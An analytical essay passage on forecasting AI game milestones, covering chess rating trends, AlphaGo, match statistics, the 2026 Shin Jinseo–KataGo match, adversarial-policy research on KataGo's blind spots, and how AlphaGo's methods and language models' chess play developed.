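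Between 1984 and 2018 the Swedish list had no jump of ten years or more. The largest was a four-year jump in 2008. Part of it came from the testers moving some programs to faster computers at the same time as a much stronger version of Rybka arrived. This steady record doesn't settle whether Deep Blue was a jump, because Deep Blue was never on the list.

The top rating on the Swedish list, which covered ordinary programs, did not pass Kasparov's best until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. Even a perfect forecast of commercial programs' ratings would therefore have put Deep Blue's victory nine years too late. The comparison is rough because the programs earned their ratings mostly against each other. The gap is largely due to money. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell.

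### Go after 2006

Before 2006, forecasters had little rating data for Go programs from which to project a trend. The programmer David Fotland warned that early ratings were unreliable because programs seldom played in human tournaments. This changed when Monte Carlo tree search arrived and programs began to play regularly on the KGS server, which ranked them on the same scale as people.

In 2011 the Japanese programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from recent progress and concluded that programs would pass the best humans in about four years. Brundage (2016) mentioned this forecast in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* the day before the match with Lee Sedol. AlphaGo won the match one year after Yamashita's date. His forecast was much closer than Hut's hundred years, and closer than Coulom's 2014 guess of about ten more years.

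Yet a careful trend forecaster might have abandoned the right date, because progress on KGS slowed after 2011 and the handicap that programs needed against top professionals stayed at about four stones. Brundage thinks that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated his forecast in 2015. Coulom made his guess in the middle of this slowdown, so a fresh look at the trend might have led to much the same answer as his judgement. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, was more optimistic. When Brundage asked him early in 2015 how long superhuman Go would take, he said five years at most.

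### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

Brundage argued that AlphaGo's arrival was less sudden than it looked. Other programs had already begun to use neural networks. Darkforest, built by one or two researchers at Facebook, had gained two or three ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, a large collection of human games and far more hardware than any earlier Go program. Brundage suggested tracking small and large projects separately, since comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone sets a large project against a small one.

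The method AI Impacts used for chess can roughly express the jump in years of earlier progress. Zen was 3 dan on KGS in 2010, and its experimental successor was briefly 7 dan at the start of 2016, a gain of about 0.8 dan a year. At 230 Elo points to a dan, that is 184 points a year. The table divides AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone by this rate, and also by half of it in case the slowdown after 2011 was the real trend.

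| Version of AlphaGo | Lead over Crazy Stone (points) | Years at 0.8 dan a year | Years at 0.4 dan a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 processors, 1 GPU | about 270 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 48 processors, 8 GPUs | 961 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,202 processors, 176 GPUs | 1,211 | 7 | 13 |

On the slower trend, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was a jump of more than ten years, the size AI Impacts was looking for in chess, but on the faster trend the jump was smaller than that. Hardware matters even more than the choice of trend. The smallest version of AlphaGo ran on a few more processors than Crazy Stone, plus one graphics chip, and was only a year and a half to three years ahead of the trend. Brundage calls this lead slight, which somewhat understates it, because a 270-point lead over Crazy Stone means winning about 83% of games.

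Most of the jump seems to have needed both the new networks and the large machines. Their contributions are hard to separate because nobody had tried Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster the size of AlphaGo's. But a good part of the surprise came from how much DeepMind was willing to spend, which nobody could have predicted from a plot of earlier Go programs.

Brundage also used DeepMind's hardware tests to forecast the match itself. Those tests allowed 2 seconds a move, while the match would allow something like 5 minutes, or 150 times as long. He extended the line and found that extra thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level, about 3500. The method survives a more pessimistic calculation. The last step in the tests, from 176 to 280 graphics chips, gained only 28 points, a rate of about 139 points for each tenfold increase. If extra time is worth as much as extra hardware, then

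3168 + 139 × log₁₀ 150 = 3470

which is nearly Lee's rating, before counting any improvement in the networks. Brundage expected such improvements too and thought AlphaGo had a very good chance.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, from 1957 to 2006. For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. Grace chose 2017 because the version of AlphaGo released that October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had just beaten Ke Jie 3–0. The later version should have been better than Ke if the earlier one could win more than 11% of its games against him.

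These two figures are hard to compare because they have different endpoints. The chess figure ends when a program on ordinary hardware passed the best human rating, while the Go figure ends with a company's most advanced system. If both end with a match victory over the top player, chess took 40 years and Go still took at least 30.

Programs improved much faster in the last part of their rise to champion level than over the whole of it, especially in Go. In chess, programs first earned ratings above 2200 in the early 1980s, passed 2500 in about 1988 and beat the champion in 1997. In Go, Zen beat John Tromp, a strong amateur, in January 2012, and AlphaGo beat Ke Jie little more than five years later. Brundage noted that hardware alone could take AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He inferred that human skill spans a fairly narrow band of the possible levels, and that if DeepMind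 had waited ten or twenty years for faster computers, its program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. A forecaster would then have had hardly any data points near the top of the human range.

Chess programs kept improving steadily after they passed the best humans. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or 47 points a year, about the rate that Kurzweil had used. Regan's estimates, which are based on the moves played, level off instead, but he warns that his method probably stops distinguishing between programs at some rating below 3100. He also explains why ratings might eventually have to level off. If a program can draw some share of its games against any opponent, no opponent can be rated far above it. A program that always draws at least 10% of its games scores at least 5%, so by the Elo formula its opponent can be rated at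 most 512 points higher.

### When a trend gives a usable date

In chess, conditions for extrapolation were unusually good after about 1980. Programs had ratings on a human scale, and the target was known and almost fixed, since the highest human rating rose by only about 100 points between Fischer's peak and Carlsen's. Computing became cheaper at a steady rate, and several teams were trying to win. Still, a straight line through three machines' ratings missed the date by four years, and two groups of experts drew opposite conclusions from similar experiments. Trends were most useful for ruling out extreme views. By 1989 nobody looking at the ratings had good reason to say that a program would never beat the best human, and a line drawn from 1967 would have made Hyatt's prediction of 2010–2020 look too late.

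Conditions for extrapolating a trend were worse in Go, because the useful record was only a few years long and a single company changed the level of investment. OpenAI found that the computing used in the largest AI training runs, up to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, grew about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A forecast based only on falling chip prices would have been too low within a year or two.

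A rating trend also doesn't show how the programs win. On Moravec's chart, ratings rose steadily to over 2700 in 1997, even as programs switched from selective search to brute force, a change McCarthy regretted.

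## What a match result does and does not measure

People extrapolated rating trends to predict when a program would become stronger than the best human, and they checked their predictions against the famous matches. A match is a rough check because it consists of a few games against one person, and different playing conditions might have produced a different winner.

### How little a few games show

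The Elo formula also works backward, from a score to a rating gap. If a player scores a fraction s of the points, the gap that would produce that score on average is

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

Deep Blue scored 3½ of 6 against Kasparov in 1997, so its score fraction s is 0.583 and the rating gap is 58 points. The last column of the table gives the chance that a player exactly as strong as the opponent would score at least as well by luck. The calculation assumes that equal chess players draw half their games and that Go players never draw.

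| Match | Winner's score | Rating gap | Chance for an equal player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy against Chess 4.7, 1978 | 3½ of 5 | 147 | 17% |
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997 | 3½ of 6 | 58 | 39% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4 of 5 | 241 | 19% |
| AlphaGo against Ke Jie, 2017 | 3 of 3 | no upper limit | 13% |

The 19% comes from counting outcomes. Five games between equal players have 32 possible sequences of wins and losses, all equally likely. A given player wins all five games in one sequence and exactly four in another five, so the chance of that player winning at least four is 6/32, or 19%. The chance that either player wins by such a margin is twice that.

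AlphaGo's 4–1 victory alone is compatible with a very wide range of strengths. By the usual 95% standard, its chance of beating Lee in a single game could have been anything from 28% to over 99%, which means it could have been anywhere from 160 rating points weaker than Lee to 900 points stronger. The later version's 60 straight wins online are much better evidence of strength. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would have less than a 5% chance of winning all 60, so the later version was probably more than 500 points stronger than those opponents, at least in fast games.

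Deep Blue has no such record, because IBM retired it. The ten games that Kasparov wanted in a third match would not have shown much either, since a player with no advantage scores at least 6 of 10 a quarter of the time. It takes about 70 games to distinguish a 58-point advantage from none. A world champion would not play that many, but programs can play each other that often, which is how the developers of the chess program Stockfish could measure a gain of up to 46 points in version 18.

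Luck also affects the dates that forecasters are trying to predict. A program 100 points weaker than the champion wins a six-game match about 10% of the time. If it played one match a year for five years without improving, it would have about a 40% chance of winning at least one. The first match victory therefore tends to come before the program is the stronger player, and it tends to come earlier when more matches are played.

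These calculations treat the games as independent, which they aren't. Losing game 2 affected Kasparov for the rest of the 1997 match. Levy lost game 4 in Toronto while experimenting, so the 147 points in the table probably understate his advantage.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

People who knew of a blind spot in KataGo had been beating the program for years before Shin Jinseo beat it on 19 July 2026. In September, PC Gamer wrongly reported that Shin had become the first human to defeat it, on 21 July. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (Cheon, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, more carefully described him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and added that he did so with two handicap stones.

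The handicap was public. The Korean site Insight had published the two-stone terms on 1 July, in Lee Ha-young's article *2점 깔고 도전합니다* (2026). The organisers, a maths textbook publisher and the Korea Economic Daily, gave Shin the stones because they accepted that the program was stronger, according to Jeong's *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (2026).

The other conditions favoured Shin too. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns, as Yangcheng Evening News reported. In Game 2, which lasted about 290 moves, Shin could average two minutes a move before his five hours ran out, while KataGo had at most 48 minutes in all. According to a machine-written brief on the Chinese site DoNews, KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model Nvidia first sold to video game players in 2020.

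In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse about the match. Morse said that White received only half a point of komi and that KataGo's handicap mode was off. With the mode on, KataGo uses what it learned from games against copies of itself that searched less, and plays more aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly.

| Game | Date (July 2026) | Result | Points Shin gave back |
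|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | KataGo won by resignation | – |
| 2 | 19 | Shin won by 4½ points | 14 |
| 3 | 21 | Shin won by 11½ points | 7 |

The last column subtracts Shin's winning margin from a starting lead of 18½ points, the figure that Guancha reported for game 3.

KataGo opened game 1 with a move so odd that Morse thought the handicap mode must be on. He still finds the move hard to explain, because KataGo should almost never play it with the mode off. By Morse's account, Shin decided that the program was setting traps and played too defensively, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre. Shin resigned after 245 moves, according to Lee Bok-jin's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026).

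Shin had hoped to win all three games, but after this defeat he thought that even one would be hard. In game 2 he chose the "flying knife", a long standard sequence that fills a whole corner, leaving the stronger side less room to catch up. Morse said that Shin had memorised the right replies from KataGo, while the program played as if he would have to work them out at the board. Later Shin survived a fight in which he briefly thought he was losing. In game 3 he avoided fights, turned a large area in the upper centre into territory and won easily. He received 250 million won and a car.

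Even three games can rule out some estimates of a player's chances. Morse estimates that FineArt, a strong Chinese program, wins about 90% of the casual games in which it gives professionals two stones, at a minute a move. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game against KataGo, he would have won at least two of the three about 3% of the time, so his real chance under the match conditions was almost certainly higher. It is hard to say how much higher, because a player with a 40% chance per game wins such a match 35% of the time, and one with an 80% chance wins it 90% of the time.

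Shin was about two stones weaker than KataGo at those settings, which is a long way from equality in a game without a handicap. Morse points out that in game 3 Shin gave back only seven points, about what the first move is worth, which seems to imply that he could hold his own as Black if White received no komi. Morse doesn't believe this, with good reason. Shin was deliberately giving up points to keep the game simple, which only works for a player who has points to spare. In an even game he would have to enter the complicated fights he was avoiding, and KataGo evaluates those more accurately than he does.

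One of those settings can be roughly priced. If KataGo had calculated during Shin's turns as well, it would have had up to six times as long. At AlphaGo's rate of 139 points for each tenfold increase in computing, the extra time would be worth

139 × log₁₀ 6 = 108 points

If Shin had an even chance in each game, that would cut it to 35%, and cut Shin's chance of winning the match from 50% to 28%. The rate comes from a different program, so the size of the effect is a guess, but this setting, which the organisers chose, could easily have decided the match.

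Shin also prepared for more than a month, and because KataGo is open source, he could practise against a copy of his opponent. Kasparov could not do this with Deep Blue. The 2026 match therefore partly measured how well the best human can play after studying one particular program.

Top players had beaten programs before when given a small handicap. Smith (2019) reported in *Human vs AI handicap go* that Lee Sedol had won a game against the program HanDol after starting with one extra move. That was a single game, so it was even weaker evidence of how large the gap was.

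### How a weak player can beat KataGo

Shin beat KataGo by playing very good Go, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that a player can also beat it while playing badly. The researchers trained a program, the adversary, solely to defeat KataGo. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of from self-play. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network, without access to its weights.

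Their first adversary, trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. These wins depended on a technicality, and when the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

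The researchers then trained another adversary against the corrected version of KataGo, and it found a real weakness. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, with KataGo's stones forming a large ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

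More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but KataGo still loses most games. Search is usually counted in visits, the number of simulations the program runs before each move. At 4,096 visits, which already makes KataGo much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

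The adversary loses to ordinary amateurs. By the Elo formula, its 97% score against KataGo puts it about 600 points above KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary, so they should be rated higher still, yet KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. No set of ratings fits all these results, because a single rating per player works only if anyone who beats a strong player is also strong.

A person can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur (6 dan, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*), learned it from the adversary's game records. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which would normally make winning hopeless against any opponent. Other people have since used the trick to beat several other leading Go programs.

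### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting some of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, with a variation on the same trick.

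Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was Wu's, after much more training. For the second, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suspected this caused it to misjudge large rings. The researchers trained new attackers against each program.

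| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, last attacker | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, new attacker | ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

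The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. A defender could also learn to stop any fixed attack with little compute, but it failed against newly trained attacks, which often took a small fraction of the compute used to train the defender. To a person, the variations look alike and are equally easy to avoid, but each one was new to the program.

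Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. KataGo corrects its bad judgements by losing games because of them. In training it plays a copy of itself, which doesn't try to capture rings and lacks the skill to do so, so a bad judgement about rings rarely loses a game and goes uncorrected. Professionals don't build these positions either, because the strategy is terrible against a competent player. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before them. A longer match against the champion would probably not have exposed it either.

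*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found a related gap without any attacker. It tested programs trained by self-play on Connect Four and Chomp, which are small enough for a computer to work out the correct move in every position. The programs played very well but missed some of the moves that perfect play requires. Training them on more of the correct answers closed much of the gap. Nobody can train a program this way for Go on a full board, because nobody knows the correct answers.

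Morse says that the well-known ring trick no longer works on KataGo and that Shin did not use it. He expects that KataGo has many other weaknesses, probably harder for people to understand, but he finds searching for them uninteresting because developers can always train the program on any that are found. His view is fair for KataGo as a practice partner, but too relaxed for judging how strong the program is. The versions that Tseng and colleagues beat had also been trained on known weaknesses, and only a test against a newly trained attacker would show whether the 2026 version is different.

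This matters for the wording of a forecast. Hofstadter asked about programs that could beat "anyone", which most people treat as equivalent to beating the champion. In Go the two have turned out to be different. By 2022 KataGo could beat every champion who played normally, but it lost to an amateur who knew its weakness.

### What to settle before the match

Anyone who bets on a match, or wants to learn something from it, can fix most of these points in the resolution terms.

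| Term | What to settle | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A named person, or whoever is ranked first on a stated date | Levy became stronger after making his bet |
| Number of games | The length of the match and who wins a tie | Levy and McCarthy never agreed on a number |
| Hardware | A limit on cost or on computing | Tromp and Cook had to add a $5,000 limit |
| Time | Limits for both sides, and whether the program may calculate on the opponent's time | KataGo had to stop during Shin's turns |
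| Handicap | Stones, komi and any special settings | Shin's two stones were worth about 18 points |
| Past games | Whether each side may study the other's games or practise against a copy | Shin could, Kasparov could not |

The terms should also say whether the developers may change the program between games. A player who finds a blind spot in game 1 can use it again in every later game if the program is fixed, but may face a different program each time if it isn't. The terms should also say whether a win by a known trick counts. Shin chose not to try one, but a bet should not depend on the player's sportsmanship.

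Morse has heard that the sponsors of the match between Shin and KataGo want to hold one every year, and that in 2027 they may keep the two stones but turn on the handicap mode and let KataGo calculate during Shin's turns. Shin could then play better than in 2026 and still lose, so a forecaster who considers only whether the human will win again could miss the improvement. To find out whether the gap is closing, the sponsors would have to use the 2026 version of KataGo, with the same settings, for at least part of the match, and play more than three games.

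Matches of this kind do not test for hidden weaknesses, so testing for them requires a separate question. One such question is whether anyone can train an attacker that wins more than half of its games against a named version of the program, running at a stated number of visits, using at most 5% of the computing used to train the program. The organisers would have to publish the program or let attackers query it, as Wang and colleagues could query KataGo.

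## Whether skill at games carried over to other tasks

The researchers who thought chess contained the core of human intellect expected a champion program to be useful elsewhere, while their critics expected it to be good only at chess. What happened after the 1997 and 2016 matches settles part of that argument, provided one distinguishes the transfer of a trained skill, in which the same program does well at a new task without changes, from the transfer of a method, in which engineers use the same approach to build a different program. For example, AlphaGo's networks cannot play chess, but DeepMind later used much of AlphaGo's training procedure to make a program that can.

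### Deep Blue after the match

Deep Blue's skill did not transfer to other tasks. After IBM retired the machine, its two cabinets went to the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History and the Computer History Museum in California. Its chess chips could not be used for anything else, and soon even chess programmers did not need them. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary PC, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2.

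IBM had promoted Deep Blue as research that would benefit business and science. According to its corporate history, IBM applied the machine's architecture to financial modelling, finding patterns in large databases and simulating molecules for drug research. The general-purpose parallel computer that held the chess chips, a type IBM already sold, was the useful part for such work. Minimax search does not help simulate a molecule, because there is no opponent looking for the best reply. IBM could mainly reuse its experience in dividing a large calculation among many processors. In December 1999 it announced Blue Gene, a $100 million project to build a much larger parallel computer and study how proteins fold.

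### What AlphaGo's successors dropped

AlphaGo's method was easier to reuse because the program had learned most of its knowledge of Go from examples. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, considers AlphaGo simple in that it combined existing methods, though at a very large scale and with careful engineering. She writes that DeepMind made its successors by removing one Go-specific ingredient after another.

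AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. A single network both suggested moves and judged positions, and the program no longer played fast games to the end. The training also changed. AlphaGo's self-play had made every move of a won game more probable, including the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero searched before each move and then trained its network to predict what the search had preferred. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.40 and move B 0.20, but after 1,600 simulations the search has tried A 400 times and B 1,000 times. Training moves the two probabilities toward 0.25 and 0.625. The next search starts from these better guesses and can improve on them again. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training reduces this quantity for each position:

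loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four of Google's neural-network chips, while the older version had used 48. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better but played worse.

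AlphaZero, announced two months later, used the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It overtook the chess program Stockfish 8 after four hours of training, as Sereda notes in *LLMs and path autonomy*, but it used 5,000 chips to generate the practice games. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of 57% or a lead of 52 rating points. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Simon and McCarthy had hoped for this kind of selective play.

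Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaZero taught itself to master any two-player game in which both sides see everything. This is true of the method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights each time, and the network that beat Stockfish could not play shogi. The method for making these programs was becoming more general, but each program's skill was still as narrow as Deep Blue's.

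MuZero (2019) planned its moves without being given the rules. AlphaZero had used an exact simulator to find the position each move would lead to, whereas MuZero learned to predict what mattered for planning, such as the likely winner and promising replies, and searched using those predictions. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned to play 57 Atari video games. DeepMind still told it which moves were legal in the actual position, but not for the later moves it considered in its search.

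Other groups have extended self-play and search to games with hidden information. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a program from four American universities, beat a four-time world champion at Stratego by 15 games to one, with four draws. It had played 163 million games against itself. Stratego players cannot see the identities of enemy pieces, so Ataraxos needed a second network to estimate them before it could search.

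### From games to algorithms and proofs

The method also worked outside games, where its gains were mostly moderate. Dean reports that MuZero's approach improved YouTube video compression by about 4% and memory allocation on chips by about as much. She reports improvements of 5–30% where DeepMind adapted AlphaGo's method to a particular problem.

AlphaTensor (2022) shows how engineers can turn a problem into a game. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a shortcut that takes 49. AlphaTensor treated the search for shortcuts as a one-player puzzle in which each move adds one multiplication and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. Most versions of the puzzle offer more than 10¹² possible moves, so the network proposes a sample instead of scoring them all. AlphaTensor found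 a solution with 47 multiplications for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. That is 4% fewer than Strassen's, and the saving grows when programmers apply the shortcut repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices. Applied five times, it multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since (47/49)⁵ = 0.81.

Hassabis calls AlphaProof (2024) the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. In AlphaProof, a position is a set of statements still to prove, and a move is a step written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. The systems took up to three days on some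 problems, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

| Program | What it kept | What it replaced or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Tree search, self-play | Human games and fast games to the end |
| AlphaZero | Training on search results | Assumptions true only of Go, such as the board's symmetry |
| MuZero | Tree search, training on search results | The exact simulator, for learned predictions |
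| AlphaTensor | Tree search guided by a network | The opponent, for a puzzle with a move count |
| AlphaProof | Search, learning from successful attempts | The board, for formal proofs, and the Go network, for a language model |

AlphaFold does not belong in this table, despite its name, because it uses neither self-play nor tree search. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned mainly from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory. Hassabis presents it as the first scientific problem that DeepMind took on once AlphaGo had shown that the technology was ready. Dean sees no ideas from AlphaGo in AlphaFold, or in AlphaEvolve, a coding system that Hassabis compares to AlphaGo's search for moves. She is right about AlphaFold's algorithm. The Go victory may well have given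 DeepMind the confidence and money to attempt protein folding, but any impressive success could have done that.

### Language models at chess

Large language models can do many kinds of task, but they play chess far less well than specialised programs. They learn first by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and one model can then write software, discuss poetry and solve mathematics problems. An advanced version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard.

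In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, held a knockout chess tournament for eight AI models. OpenAI's o3 won, and xAI's Grok 4 came second. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 one of 1395, and puts the rating a program needs to enter the leading championship for chess engines at about 3000. The chess engine Stockfish had recently passed 3700, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*. A knockout involves too few games to rank players reliably, so the organisers based their ratings on a separate event in which every model played every other. Google promised over a hundred games per pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, but the organisers later gave the figure as "40+".

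In the continuing contest described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model receives the position and the moves so far as text and must answer with a move. It gets no list of legal moves and no chess program to consult, and it loses the game if it gives four illegal answers in a row. Analysis with Stockfish showed that the models were roughly level in the opening and far apart by the middle game, as one would expect if they had learned the usual openings from text and then had to work out later moves without them.

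The table combines their results from early 2026 with the November ratings in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The last column uses the Elo formula to give each model's expected score in a game against the top model on the same list.

| List | Model | Chess rating | Expected score against the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | – |
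| Early 2026 | o3 | 1009 | 0.14 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 933 | 0.09 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 0.002 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 0.23 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 0.13 |

Each list sets its weakest model at 0, so these numbers are not comparable to human ratings, and the rise from 1325 to 1648 does not measure a year's progress.

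Two sources place the models on the scale of Lichess, a free chess site whose ratings tend to run higher than FIDE's at club level. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a hobbyist's list, puts the year-old Gemini 3 Pro at 1963 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867, though the latter rating comes from only 11 games and has a range of 1637 to 2098. The figures in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) imply a rating below 2250 for the Gemini model it tested. These ratings are at the level of club players, or strong club players at best. Even if Stockfish's rating would be 500 points lower on the Lichess scale, a model rated 2250 would score only about 4 points in 1,000 games against it.

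### Why the models play worse

Oran Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow the search, much as people do, while Stockfish examines millions of positions a second. He cites the models' written reasoning, which mentions pawn structure and king safety. If Kelly is right, language models play in the style McCarthy wanted, but they lose badly to engines like Stockfish, which play in the style McCarthy regretted. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its move, though, so the resemblance to human play is uncertain.

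In ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, a core member of the AlphaGo team argues that language models, which predict one word after another, lack the search that produced move 37. He says people wrongly credit the move to machine intuition, when it came from comparing possible continuations. He is right about move 37, since AlphaGo's policy network had given it a very low probability. It is less clear whether language models lack anything comparable, because recent ones write out and compare alternatives before they answer.

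Training for chess also explains much of the gap. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* describes Queen, a language model trained over seven rounds on the results of search, an idea close to AlphaGo Zero's. Queen's estimated Lichess rating rose from 1782 to 2697. That put it more than 450 points above one general model, Gemini, and 600 above another, OpenAI's Sol, although each model played only 32 games.

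### Broad ability and champion chess came separately

Unlike Deep Blue, which was a chess champion without broad ability, language models have acquired a good deal of broad ability, including the ability to write software, but none has become a chess champion. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads the general capability index of the research group Epoch AI and holds Epoch's record for mathematics. Yet it is only third on the November chess list.

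Hofstadter's poetry-loving chess champion has turned out to be two machines. One will talk about poetry and the other wins at chess.

Skill at games is not completely separate from skill at other tasks. A single language model plays chess, poker and a social deduction game with the same weights, which no version of AlphaZero could do, and newer models have generally become better at chess as they improved at other things. Their other skills may have carried over to chess, or the companies may have trained them on more chess. The ratings also describe models working without tools. An AI agent with a computer can run Stockfish or write its own engine, as a human programmer would, and with that engine it plays far better than the model alone.

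For Go there is less evidence. Plomecka and colleagues include ten games, among them checkers and poker, but Go is not one of them.

### Results that a computer can check

One method may have worked on Go, matrix multiplication and formal proof because a computer can check the result in each case, by counting the territory, multiplying out the matrices or running the proof through Lean. A program can then make millions of attempts and learn from the outcomes without a person grading them. A computer can also check much of software by running tests on the code. If this explanation is right, the game victories were early evidence of which other tasks machines would learn quickly.

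In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their own test of open-ended work, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

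Chess and AlphaFold both fit poorly with a strong version of this view. Checkmate is very easy to check, yet models that do Olympiad mathematics play chess at the level of club players. A checkable result makes this kind of training possible, but a developer must still decide to do it, as Queen's did. AlphaFold succeeded even though checking a predicted protein structure takes slow laboratory work, because biologists had already determined so many structures.

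Games also make training easier in ways that a proof checker does not. Self-play always provides an opponent of about the right strength, whereas Lean can check a proof but cannot supply the next problem. DeepMind had to generate tens of millions of formal problems for AlphaProof, and for the hardest Olympiad questions it trained the program on variations of the question. A simulated game of Go is also a real game, whereas a simulated drug trial might be just as easy to score and still wrongly predict how patients respond.

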